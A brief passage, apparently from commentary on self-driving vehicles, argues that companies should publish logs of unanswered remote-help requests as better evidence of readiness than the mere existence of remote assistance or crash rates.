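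Each company already has a log of the requests for remote help that nobody answered in time. It could publish where those vehicles stopped, how long they stayed there, and whether anyone was hurt or held up as a result. These records would be better evidence of readiness than the existence of remote help, which critics sometimes treat as proof that the vehicles are not autonomous. They would also be better evidence than crash rates, which companies sometimes cite to prove that the help doesn't matter.
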